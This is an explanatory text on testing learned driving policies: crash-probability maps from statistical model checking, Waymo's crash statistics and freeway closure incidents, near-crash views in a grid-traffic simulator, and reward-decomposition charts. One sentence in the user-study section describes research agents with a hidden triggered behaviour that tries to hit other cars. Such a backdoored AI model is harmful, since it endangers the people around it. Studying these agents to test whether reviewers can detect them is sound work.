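In Racetrack, the driver chooses an acceleration, and the car may slip at random. Once a trained network chooses the acceleration, only the slip remains uncertain, so the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next. Each starting state therefore has a definite probability of ending in a crash. For the fast drive towards the crosswalk, that probability was 19%, which was easy to calculate by hand because only two braking attempts mattered.

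Two methods can find the crash probability in larger problems. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates it from the transition probabilities of the whole state space, which the computer has to hold in memory. It can also calculate the best probability any policy could achieve, without fixing the actions in advance. *Statistical model checking* simulates many runs and takes the fraction that crash. A thousand simulated fast drives would produce about 190 crashes, and the estimate would usually be within 2.4 percentage points of the true probability. Its memory use does not grow with the number of states, and it needs only the network's action for each state the simulation reaches. The method is called deep statistical model checking when a deep neural network picks the actions.

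From each start, Gros and colleagues measure the crash probability, which is the chance that the car hits a wall or leaves the map, and the goal probability, which is the chance that it reaches the goal without crashing first. The two may not add up to 1, because a car can stand still or drive in circles until the simulator stops the run after 10,000 steps. A policy that never moves the car has a crash probability of zero, so it would look perfect on the crash map alone.

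Neither number involves the reward, which the researchers tuned to make training work. They set the reward for a crash between −20 and −50 because the networks learned to stay put or drive in circles when the penalty was heavier, and to crash quickly when it was lighter. A penalty of −50 therefore doesn't measure how bad a crash is, and an engineer who cares about crashes has to count them separately.

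### What the maps showed on three tracks

The researchers trained networks on three tracks with a 20% chance of slipping at each step, twice the rate in Gros's thesis. For each track, they tested the network with the highest return, starting the car from every cell at zero velocity. On the smallest track, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, Barto-big and Ring, they exceeded 0.5 over large parts of the map. The risk generally rose with distance from the goal, as expected, since a longer drive gives the car more chances to slip. The smallest track also had a patch of higher risk at the left turn before the goal.

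A high crash probability may mean that the network drives badly or that the road is difficult. To distinguish between these, Gros and colleagues stress-tested the network on Barto-big by raising the chance of slipping to 50% without retraining. They then used probabilistic model checking to calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from each cell. Even the best policy could not always reach the goal, but the network matched it only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere.

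This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because the optimal policy is calculated for a road that slips 50% of the time, while the network trained on one that slips 20% of the time. The gap therefore reflects both poor driving and unfamiliar conditions. The researchers show the optimum only for the 50% road, so it remains unclear how much of the risk at 20% a better policy could have avoided. Comparing against an optimal policy is still useful. In the crosswalk example, it would show that no policy could avoid a crash from the state at one cell and speed 2, which neither the chosen action nor the crash probability reveals by itself.

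The maps were also useful for choosing between networks. On Barto-big, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs and was highest at the end, and the overall goal probability rose too. But in one area near the start of the track, the goal probability fell below 0.25. A developer who followed the usual practice of keeping the network with the highest return would have picked one that mostly failed from there.

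Two networks were trained on Ring, a track with two routes to the goal. One began every training run on the start line, and the other began its runs anywhere on the map. The first network took about 17,000 runs to reach the goal for the first time. It happened to take the bottom route, and from then on its training ignored the top of the track completely. This failure is obvious in the map of goal probabilities but can't be seen in the plot of return during training. The two networks' returns also aren't comparable, because runs that start at random places are shorter on average, so discounting reduces their returns less.

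Engineers can use such a map to decide where to train next. The project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a follow-up in which the researchers test the network at regular intervals and train it more in the regions where it does badly. They do this because training maximises average reward, which can neglect rare but critical situations. They report that the tests significantly improved performance in those situations.

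### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the true crash probability from some start is p. The chance of seeing no crash in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest crash probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that a crash rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a crash. One crash in those 3,000 runs raises the upper limit to about 1 in 630. The engineer would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further crash, to bring the limit below 1 in 1,000.

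Estimating a probability that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 is a different task. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. It states that the observed fraction of crashes differs from p by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. The cost rises with the square of the precision:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed from each start |
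|---|---|
| Crash rate below 1 in 100, if no run crashes | 300 |
| Crash rate below 1 in 1,000, if no run crashes | 3,000 |
| Crash rate below 1 in 10,000, if no run crashes | 30,000 |
| Any crash rate to within 0.01 | 18,400 |
| Any crash rate to within 0.001 | 1,840,000 |

Gros and colleagues chose an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The number of runs their software used varied from cell to cell with how mixed the outcomes were, so it did not need 18,400 runs everywhere. The usual approximation for the number of runs, 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01², gives about 9,600 when the crash probability p is 0.5, 3,460 when it is 0.1 and 380 when it is 0.01.

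The same formula explains the differences in computing time. Half-trained networks took longest to test. Barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so both were quick to test. A simple hand-written controller, which braked near walls and otherwise accelerated towards the goal, also needed more runs than the trained networks because it took more risks and its results varied more.

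An estimate with an error of 0.01 can be used to reject a bad policy, but it is too coarse to show that a policy is safe. A cell with an estimate of zero may still have a true crash probability of nearly 1%, which would be intolerable for a real car if it applied to every trip. At these settings, the map cannot be used to distinguish a policy that crashes once in 200 drives from one that crashes once in 200,000.

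The confidence level also applies to each cell separately. On a track with 606 free cells, such as Maze, up to 5% of the estimates, or about 30, could be off by more than 0.01. The cells with the best and worst estimates are especially likely to be among them. To be 95% confident in all 606 estimates at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 50,500 runs per cell.

Computing power limits how far this can go. Gros and colleagues divided Barto-big's cells into smaller ones, creating versions with up to almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per cell hardly changed, but each run took longer and there were many more cells. The whole study used 158,377 hours of processing time, or 18 years on one machine. These maps covered only starts at zero velocity. Checking all 73,326 combinations of position and velocity on Maze for a crash rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 220 million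 runs, even if none of them crashed.

### Tracing a crash back to its start

*TraceVis*, the viewer that later gained the Q-value symbols, draws each track cell as a box whose colour and height show the crash probability for the selected starting velocity. The user can change the starting cell and velocity directly on the track.

It also shows where crashes happen. Boxes along the walls and borders are taller where a car from the selected start is more likely to crash. When the user selects all starting velocities, each spot gets several thinner boxes, one per velocity, with matching colours and positions.

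A starting cell with a crash probability of 0.3 has the same colour on the map wherever the crashes occur. If nearly all of them occur on one stretch of wall after a bend, the policy probably enters that bend too fast. If they are scattered around the track, it is more likely that the policy generally drives close to walls.

*TraceVis* can then draw the runs themselves. Thousands of lines from one start would cover each other, so the software stacks them and groups them by where they end. It colors successful runs blue and crashed ones orange to red. Another view merges runs that take the same path and draws arcs between the cells, with higher arcs for more common moves. A third view shows time as height, which separates a quick drive to the goal from a slow one along the same path.

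### What the map adds and what it assumes

An action heatmap shows one decision per state, but a crash depends on a series of decisions. The network that copied an optimal planner strayed from an optimal action only about once in 23 moves, yet it often failed to reach the goal. If its errors were independent, it would have a 41% chance of getting through 20 moves without one. A crash-probability map shows the combined effect of these decisions, including whether the errors matter, but not which decision was wrong. To find that decision, an engineer has to follow the runs from a dangerous start to the crash and look at the actions and Q-values along the way.

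The crash probability also depends on both the policy and the simulator. On Barto-big, the same network produced two very different maps when only the chance of slipping changed. If the real road is more slippery than the simulated one, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct for the difference. Gros and colleagues also note that a network driving from camera images would need an extra step to turn each state of the model into an image, which they leave to future work.

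The choice of starting states is also an assumption. A map drawn at zero velocity gives every cell equal space, although a car seldom stands still in the middle of a track. It omits states in which the car enters a bend at speed, unless a run passes through one. Three thousand crash-free runs from each cell support a claim about those cells, at that velocity, on that simulated road. They provide no evidence about situations the simulator doesn't contain, such as a lane closed for construction.

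### Waymo's record on city streets

Nobody can restart a car on a real road thousands of times from the same state, so companies count crashes and divide by the distance driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the largest such record. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over that distance. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower.

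The count includes every crash in which someone reported an injury, regardless of fault. It comes from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figure is harder to calculate, and each step affects the result.

Waymo starts with crashes that the police recorded for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet that reports every crash involving one of its own cars.

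In the last step, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that go unreported. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo also compares crashes in which an airbag opened, without any correction, and again finds a reduction of 82%.

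Chance is not a plausible explanation either. A rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles means about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Deaths are too rare for the same analysis, and Waymo gives no separate result for them. Even if there were no fatal crashes over this distance, the rule of 3/n would put the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

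The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, found similar results for earlier years. It went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report. It could not calculate crash rates for other operators because they don't publish their mileage.

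In both analyses, the results vary widely around the average. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end crashes fell by 48%. These breakdowns are the closest equivalent in the road data to a crash-probability map, but their categories are far broader than one cell at one velocity.

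### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By November 2026, its cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports a June recall, meant to fix the software, after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

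On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo had paused freeway rides across the country after similar incidents in May and brought them back gradually from late July. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

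The department complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

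None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which compares driving on surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries. A car that drives between the cones and stops without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, so it slightly lowers the crash rate.

The average would barely change even if some of these errors did injure people. A crash rate per mile is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs per mile multiplied by the chance that it leads to an injury crash. Suppose a car meets a confusing closure once in a million miles, enters it half the time, and injures someone in one of every ten entries. Closures would then add 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 crashes per million miles. This would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

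However, workers behind the cones face the risk in that one situation, which a citywide average doesn't measure. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same policy tend to make the same mistake, and three of them entered the closure near Burlingame. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, also cautions that Waymo's current software and vehicles may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo responds to this kind of objection that splitting the record by software version would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that it checks each new version separately before release.

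California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. More miles on ordinary streets cannot show this. Calculating a failure rate from the 13 cases known by June would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If regulators wanted evidence that cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake, by the same arithmetic as in Racetrack. The closures would also have to differ, because the policy would probably make the same choice each time it passed the same row of cones, so 3,000 passes would be close to a single test. A simulator could supply enough varied closures, but the result would then depend on how closely its signs, cones and lighting resemble those on a real freeway.

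## Grid-world traffic: where near-crashes happen

A computer can evaluate a policy in every Racetrack state because the car is alone on the track. With other cars on the road, the right action also depends on where they are, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros and colleagues therefore recorded runs in simulated traffic and marked on the map where the car crashed or nearly crashed, instead of trying to show every state.

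### How traffic multiplies the states

The Racetrack map Maze has 73,326 states with one car. If each additional car can be in any of the map's 606 free cells, adding a car multiplies the number of states by 606, because every existing state can occur with the new car in any of those cells. With k other cars, there are 73,326 × 606ᵏ states.

The desktop computer that evaluated ten policies on Maze ran the networks about 229,000 times per second. At that speed, evaluating one policy in every state would take:

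| Other cars | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73,326 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 | 44 million | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 27 billion | 33 hours |
| 3 | 16 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 9.9 quadrillion | 1,370 years |

These figures are somewhat too high because they count a situation again when two identical cars swap places. With four other cars, correcting for this divides the total by 24, which still leaves 57 years. The figures also leave out the other cars' speeds and directions, and including those would raise the total.

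The number of maps becomes too large for a person to review long before it becomes too large for a computer to handle. With just one other car, an engineer would already have to look at 606 versions of the Maze map.

A crash-probability map works better with other traffic, because the simulator can place the other cars at random in each run. But each colour is then an average over all those placements, so an engineer could see that a crossing is dangerous but not which positions of the other cars make it dangerous.

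### ProcGrid Traffic Gym

The 2025 study uses ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG), an extension of Racetrack. The car still chooses among nine accelerations, but for each training run the program builds a new map from 9 × 9-cell tiles, such as straights, turns and crossings. A simple route finder marks the way to the goal with subgoals, as a navigation device would. The policy only has to get from one subgoal to the next without an accident.

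Three kinds of road surface can disrupt the car's movement. On ice, it may slide in a random direction. On sand, its wheels may spin, which resets its velocity to 0. Broken road may damage its tyres, which limits its speed to 1 for the rest of the run. The PGTG documentation gives default probabilities of 10% for ice and broken road and 20% for sand. These apply separately to each cell the car passes through, whereas a Racetrack car can slip only once per step. A move across two cells of broken road therefore has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of damaging the tyres.

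The other cars keep to the right-hand lane, move one cell per step and decide at random whether to turn at a crossing. When one leaves the map, another appears at an edge or a dead end, so their number stays the same.

Gros and colleagues trained a neural network by deep Q-learning. They began with small maps with only straight roads and no traffic, then added hazards and other cars step by step, an approach called *curriculum learning*. The network's input covers only a window of fixed size, so it can drive on maps much larger than those it trained on.

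By default, a car sees only the tile it is in. A car about to leave a tile can't see the traffic on the next one, so a cluster of near-crashes just past a tile border may come from missing information rather than a bad choice.

The environment has since become a benchmark. In *PGTG*, Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026) point out that subgoal rewards let researchers study safety separately from exploration, which is hard to do in Racetrack, as training on the Ring map showed. The August 2026 release, listed on PyPI's *ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG)* page, includes an example of a statistical evaluation, so users can also measure how a trained policy performs over many runs.

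### Counting the steps to a collision

For every state in the recorded runs, the tool calculates D, the number of steps until the car would hit another car if both kept their present velocity:

D = the smallest k ≥ 0 for which the two cars collide after k steps, or ∞ if they never do

Traffic researchers call D the *time to collision*. Suppose the car is driving at two cells per step, three cells behind another car that moves at one cell per step. The gap shrinks by one cell per step, so D = 3. A crash has D = 0, and the tool treats states with D from 0 to 3 as critical.

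A policy can reach a critical state without making a mistake. In this example, the car only has to slow down by 1 to stay behind the other car. A policy that always brakes here is driving well, but it still adds a critical state to the map whenever it catches up with traffic.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose each lane is one cell wide. The policy's car is at (5, 1), driving up the map at one cell per step, and an oncoming car is at (4, 4), driving down in the next lane. If both kept going straight, they would pass side by side, so D is infinite. But the oncoming car moves to (4, 3) and then turns left into (5, 3), just as the policy's car arrives there. They crash even though no earlier state counted as critical.

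If the policy's car had started one cell further back, it would have entered (5, 3) one step after the other car. The cars would have missed each other, and the map would show nothing.

The tool can also miss an unavoidable crash into a wall, because it counts a wall only once the car has hit it. For example, a car at speed 5 needs ten cells to stop, so it is certain to crash in a straight corridor with a wall eight cells ahead. The tool doesn't mark this state as critical if there is no traffic nearby.

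Time to collision is well known to work poorly at crossings. Gros and colleagues take their definition from *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review by Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues. The reviewers warn that, with most models of how vehicles move, the measure's validity is "greatly reduced" at intersections. In their worked example, a car turning left in front of oncoming traffic, they reject the measure because a simple model may not predict a collision for long enough.

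One measure it keeps is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one car leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Calculating this requires only a record of where the cars went, with no prediction. The tool works from recorded runs, so it could calculate this time too, and would then catch the near-miss at the crossing.

Tests on real crashes are also evidence against assuming constant velocity. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-dimensional version of time to collision as a warning signal on crashes from SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving. Averaged over the settings that catch at least 90% of crashes, its false-alarm rate was 48%, compared with 14% for a score that a network had learned from another study's crashes and near-crashes.

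PGTG's traffic is easier to predict than real drivers because it never changes speed and turns only at bends and crossings. D should therefore work better on PGTG's straight roads than these figures indicate. It is least reliable at crossings, where much of the interesting driving happens.

A more cautious measure would consider everything the cars could do next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one such measure, the earliest time at which two vehicles could occupy the same space. It would flag the oncoming car before the car turned, but it would also flag many cars that only drive past. In one test, a measure based on it stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

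### From rings to a single run

The tool counts the critical states at each map position and draws them as a circle with four rings, from D = 0 at the centre to D = 3 at the edge. Each ring's colour shows how many states it contains. The tool enlarges the inner rings so that crashes and the closest near-crashes stand out.

Clicking on a circle opens a list of its states. For the selected state, dotted lines show where the two cars are heading, and a red cross marks where they would meet.

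A *parallel coordinates plot* appears next to the map. It has one vertical axis for each property of a state, including D, the car's velocity, the number of other cars in view, the distance to a wall and whether a crash followed. Each state is a line that crosses each axis at the state's value for that property. Users can select a range on any axis, and the map shows only the matching states. For example, they can select the states with D = 1 and compare those where the car escaped with those where it crashed.

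From there, the user can open the whole run. Circles joined by arrows show the car's path, and grey lines show the other cars. Red marks critical states, and yellow marks other irregular ones, such as when the car is standing still, has damaged tyres or has just slipped. The tool also draws the car's velocity and chosen acceleration at each step, so the user can see both where the policy was steering the car and where it ended up. In one of the researchers' examples, a hazard pushes the car off its intended path and into the way of oncoming traffic, and the policy then steers clear. Someone who saw only the path might blame the policy for the swerve.

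This display uses no data from inside the network, so it would work equally well for a hand-written controller. But unlike the Q-Glyphs in Racetrack, it doesn't show how the policy rates the actions it didn't choose.

The rings show counts of critical states, which depend on where the car drives most. Suppose the recorded runs pass through a busy crossing 1,000 times, with 50 critical states, and through a side street 20 times, with 10. The crossing looks worse on the map, although a visit to the side street is ten times as likely to produce a critical state. Dividing each count by the number of visits would correct this.

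No correction can add situations that the runs never reached. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show how much ordinary runs can miss. They tested a commercial truck planner in a simulator where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. None of the 2,000 runs had a collision, so a map of them would have had an empty centre in every circle.

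The researchers then trained two search methods to find errors that cause crashes. One caused a collision in about 95% of 300 test runs, mostly through unlikely combinations of errors. The other kept to errors about as likely as those in the ordinary runs and still caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

Warner and colleagues also sorted these nine cases by whether the truck could have stopped. In four, it would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which it could not do. They attributed the other five to the planner. D does not separate the two kinds, so a PGTG user has to tell them apart from the run view.

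The truck results give some support for time to collision. It fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, which is a useful warning in a simple cut-in.

An engineer could load the runs from such a search into the PGTG tool, since it accepts any set of runs. The rings would then show where the policy can fail, but would no longer show how often it fails.

### The 68-student study

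Gros and colleagues recruited 68 students on campus and split them equally between the full tool and a plainer display, adding the comparison group that the earlier Racetrack study of Q-value symbols lacked. The plainer display showed the runs and marked where the car had slipped, but left out the rings, velocities, chosen actions and red critical states. All participants first had an untimed warm-up, with an explanation of critical situations that they could consult throughout.

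In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to sort given situations into seven classes. The classes were based on whether the situation was critical, whether there was an accident, and the reason for the outcome, such as a slip, luck or the policy's own reaction. Two classes covered accidents without a critical situation, so the study allowed for crashes that D doesn't predict.

The text describes seven situations, but the published results cover six. The tool group did better on all but one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.08, for an unavoidable accident. If the tool had no effect, at least one of six independent tests would still have about a 39% chance of producing a p-value that low.

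The study was also too small to detect modest differences on individual questions. With 34 people in each group, success rates near 50% have to differ by about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed the effect of a tool that helped one person in ten.

The classes overlap, which may have added to the noise. A car can slip on ice into a position where no action can prevent an accident, so the accident is both unavoidable and caused by a slip. Gros and colleagues label one example as unavoidable in the caption but as caused by a slip in the text.

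In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find one situation of each class themselves and explain why it belonged there. Two experts marked the answers. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers than the other group and correctly explained 90.14% of them, a 22% improvement. Both differences were significant at the 99% level, with a medium effect on correct answers and a large one on correctly explained answers. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, including people who gave answers such as "the driver was asleep", and excluding some of them did not change the findings.

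This is good evidence that the tool helps people search through runs, which is the purpose of its rings and filters, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand the policy better. Participants had to say whether a situation was critical, and the tool coloured critical states red while the plainer display did not, so part of the advantage may come from reading the answer off the colour. A third group with the red marks but no rings or filters would have shown how much of the advantage came from the colour alone.

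Participants also never had to decide whether the policy was safe enough to use, although Gros and colleagues designed the tool for experts who certify a policy or identify its faults. Other studies come closer to testing that decision. *xSRL* (2024) compared how accurately people answered questions about safe and unsafe agents in a navigation task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students examined driving agents with a hidden second behaviour. One drove normally until a trigger occurred, then tried to hit other cars.

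Planting a fault in a policy would give such a study a known right answer. Researchers could train one PGTG policy that yields to oncoming cars turning left and another that doesn't, then count how many people approve the second one. Because D often misses those encounters, the study would test whether the map shows the fault as well as whether people notice it.

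## Simulated highway: expected reward split into parts

The PGTG tool shows what a car did in traffic, but not how its policy rated the other actions. *Reward decomposition* provides those ratings and splits each one by type of reward. The designer divides the reward into named parts, such as speed and lane choice, and a network learns a separate Q-value for each part. A bar chart then shows which kinds of reward the policy expects from each action. In a 2022 study of 127 people, such charts helped participants work out which rewards each car on a simulated highway prioritized. The charts had no bar for crashes, so they did not show the risk of one.

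### One Q-value for each component

If the reward at each step is a sum of components, the return is too, and so is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here Q₁(s, a) is the Q-value for the first component alone, and the car takes the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a car earns most for speed, less for changing lanes and least for driving in the right-most lane. It is in the middle lane, coming up behind a slower car, and its Q-values are:

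| Action | Changing lanes | Speed | Right-most lane | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 9 | 50 | 1 | 60 |
| Move right | 9 | 47 | 6 | 62 |
| Slow down | 5 | 40 | 3 | 48 |

The car moves right. Speed has the tallest bar for every action, but it doesn't explain this choice, because the expected speed reward is higher on the left. Subtracting the first row from the second gives 0 for changing lanes, −3 for speed and +5 for the right-most lane. The car therefore moves right because of the right-most lane reward, even though that reward is the smallest per step.

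*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed drawing these differences as bars. When there are many components, their software picks out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, that set contains only the right-most lane component, because its advantage of 5 is more than the total disadvantage of 3.

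Separate components also make some of a network's errors easier to spot. A component made up only of penalties can't have a positive Q-value, so any positive estimate must be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive estimates for such components in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They traced these to small errors early in training, which grew because the network learns from its own estimates. These errors would have been hard to notice in a single combined Q-value.

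### Components that assume different futures

The formula holds only if every component's Q-value assumes the same future actions. The best-known way of learning the components breaks this condition. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to speed up learning, not to explain decisions. Each component c has its own output layer, or *head*, which learns from this target:

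r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′)

Each head takes its own maximum, as if the car would pursue that one component from the next step onwards. Suppose the car is one step from a fork where going left earns 10 for speed only and going right earns 10 for lane choice only. With γ = 0.9, each head predicts 9, so the sum is 18, but the car can earn at most 9. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the sum would differ from the true Q-value, but accepted this because the heads' values were easier to learn and could still produce a good policy.

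However, an explanation needs accurate components. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a policy with independent heads in a small grid world, where it stopped directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. The bars showed that the gold head predicted the policy could still collect gold elsewhere if the run continued, and the treasure head predicted the treasure would still be available later, so waiting always seemed better.

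They fix this by finding the next action with the highest *total* Q-value and using it in every component's target. They proved that this method converges to the correct Q-value for each component when the Q-values are stored in a table.

### Choosing which moments to show

Each bar chart explains one decision, so someone has to choose which decisions to look at. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed for this purpose, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

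I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This score is close to PolicyExplainer's criticality, which subtracts the average Q-value instead of the worst one. The algorithm runs the policy in a simulator, keeps the highest-scoring states and adds the steps just before and after each one to make a short clip. It leaves a minimum gap between clips so they don't all show the same event.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on 40 people, who watched pairs of Pac-Man policies and chose one to play on their behalf. People picked the better policy more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the opening moments of a game.

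The main weakness for a safety review is that the scores come from the policy's own Q-values. If a network has not learned that a gap between two lorries is too narrow, it may give similar Q-values to entering the gap and staying out. The state then gets a low score, so the reviewer never sees it. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for poorly trained policies and suggest combining the scores of several policies.

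### Four highway policies and 127 viewers

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested bars and HIGHLIGHTS together. In their highway simulator, a car drives among others on several lanes and can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. They trained four policies, each with its own rewards:

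| Policy | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A crash cost every policy 3 points and ended the run, which otherwise lasted 80 steps.

The researchers recruited 164 people online and kept 127 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person saw eight moments from each policy's drives. Half of the four groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw randomly sampled moments. Within each half, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with bars. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the policy prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

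Both groups with bars identified the priorities better than both groups without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. These p-values are not very strong evidence, since a strict correction for four comparisons would require a value below 0.0125. But in the same comparisons with 159 people and a Pac-Man game, all four p-values were below 0.001, so the benefit of the bars is probably real. Choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference on the highway.

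"Fast and Furious" was a difficult case because its rewards for speeding up and changing lanes were fairly close. The success rates for this policy were:

| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Images with bars | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Guessing among the three answers would give a success rate of 0.33, so the people who watched videos did no better than chance. Septon and colleagues take the 0.55 as a sign that HIGHLIGHTS adds something when priorities are close. However, its 95% confidence interval (0.41 to 0.69) overlaps the interval for 0.44 (0.34 to 0.54), so chance could explain the difference.

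Satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the highway groups, even though people who watched videos understood the policies less well. A developer who chose a display by asking users whether they liked it would have missed the advantage of the bars.

As the researchers point out, the task also suited the bars unusually well, because it involved identifying which reward a policy preferred, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward under that policy. The network learned its components with independent heads, so each bar showed what to expect if the car pursued only that reward. The researchers checked that splitting the network did not reduce the total reward, but this doesn't establish that the individual bars were accurate.

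### Why the risk of a crash is invisible

The highway network had three heads, one for each positive reward, and none for crashes. The policies still had a strong reason to avoid crashing, mainly because a crashed car earns no further reward. Suppose a car earns 8 points per step for speed and γ = 0.9. If it keeps driving, its expected return is 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. (The 80-step limit makes almost no difference, because rewards that far ahead are heavily discounted.) If it crashes at the next step, it loses those 80 points and receives a penalty of 3, so the penalty makes up less than 4% of the total loss.

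This deterrent works only while the expected future reward is positive. One of the Lunar Lander policies that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained with independent heads favored crashing, because its heads for fuel use, speed and instability predicted further penalties that a crash would end.

On the highway, the risk of a crash makes the bars shorter, but a viewer can't tell how tall they would have been without it. Suppose speed is the only reward and the car has two options:

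- **Slow down.** The car is safe and earns 6.4 points per step from now on, so its speed bar is 6.4 / 0.1 = 64.
- **Speed up.** The car has a 20% chance of crashing immediately. Otherwise it is safe and earns 8 points per step, so its speed bar is 0.8 × 80 = 64.

The bars are equally tall, although one action has a one-in-five chance of a crash. A separate bar for the crash penalty would hardly help, because its height would be only 0.2 × −3 = −0.6.

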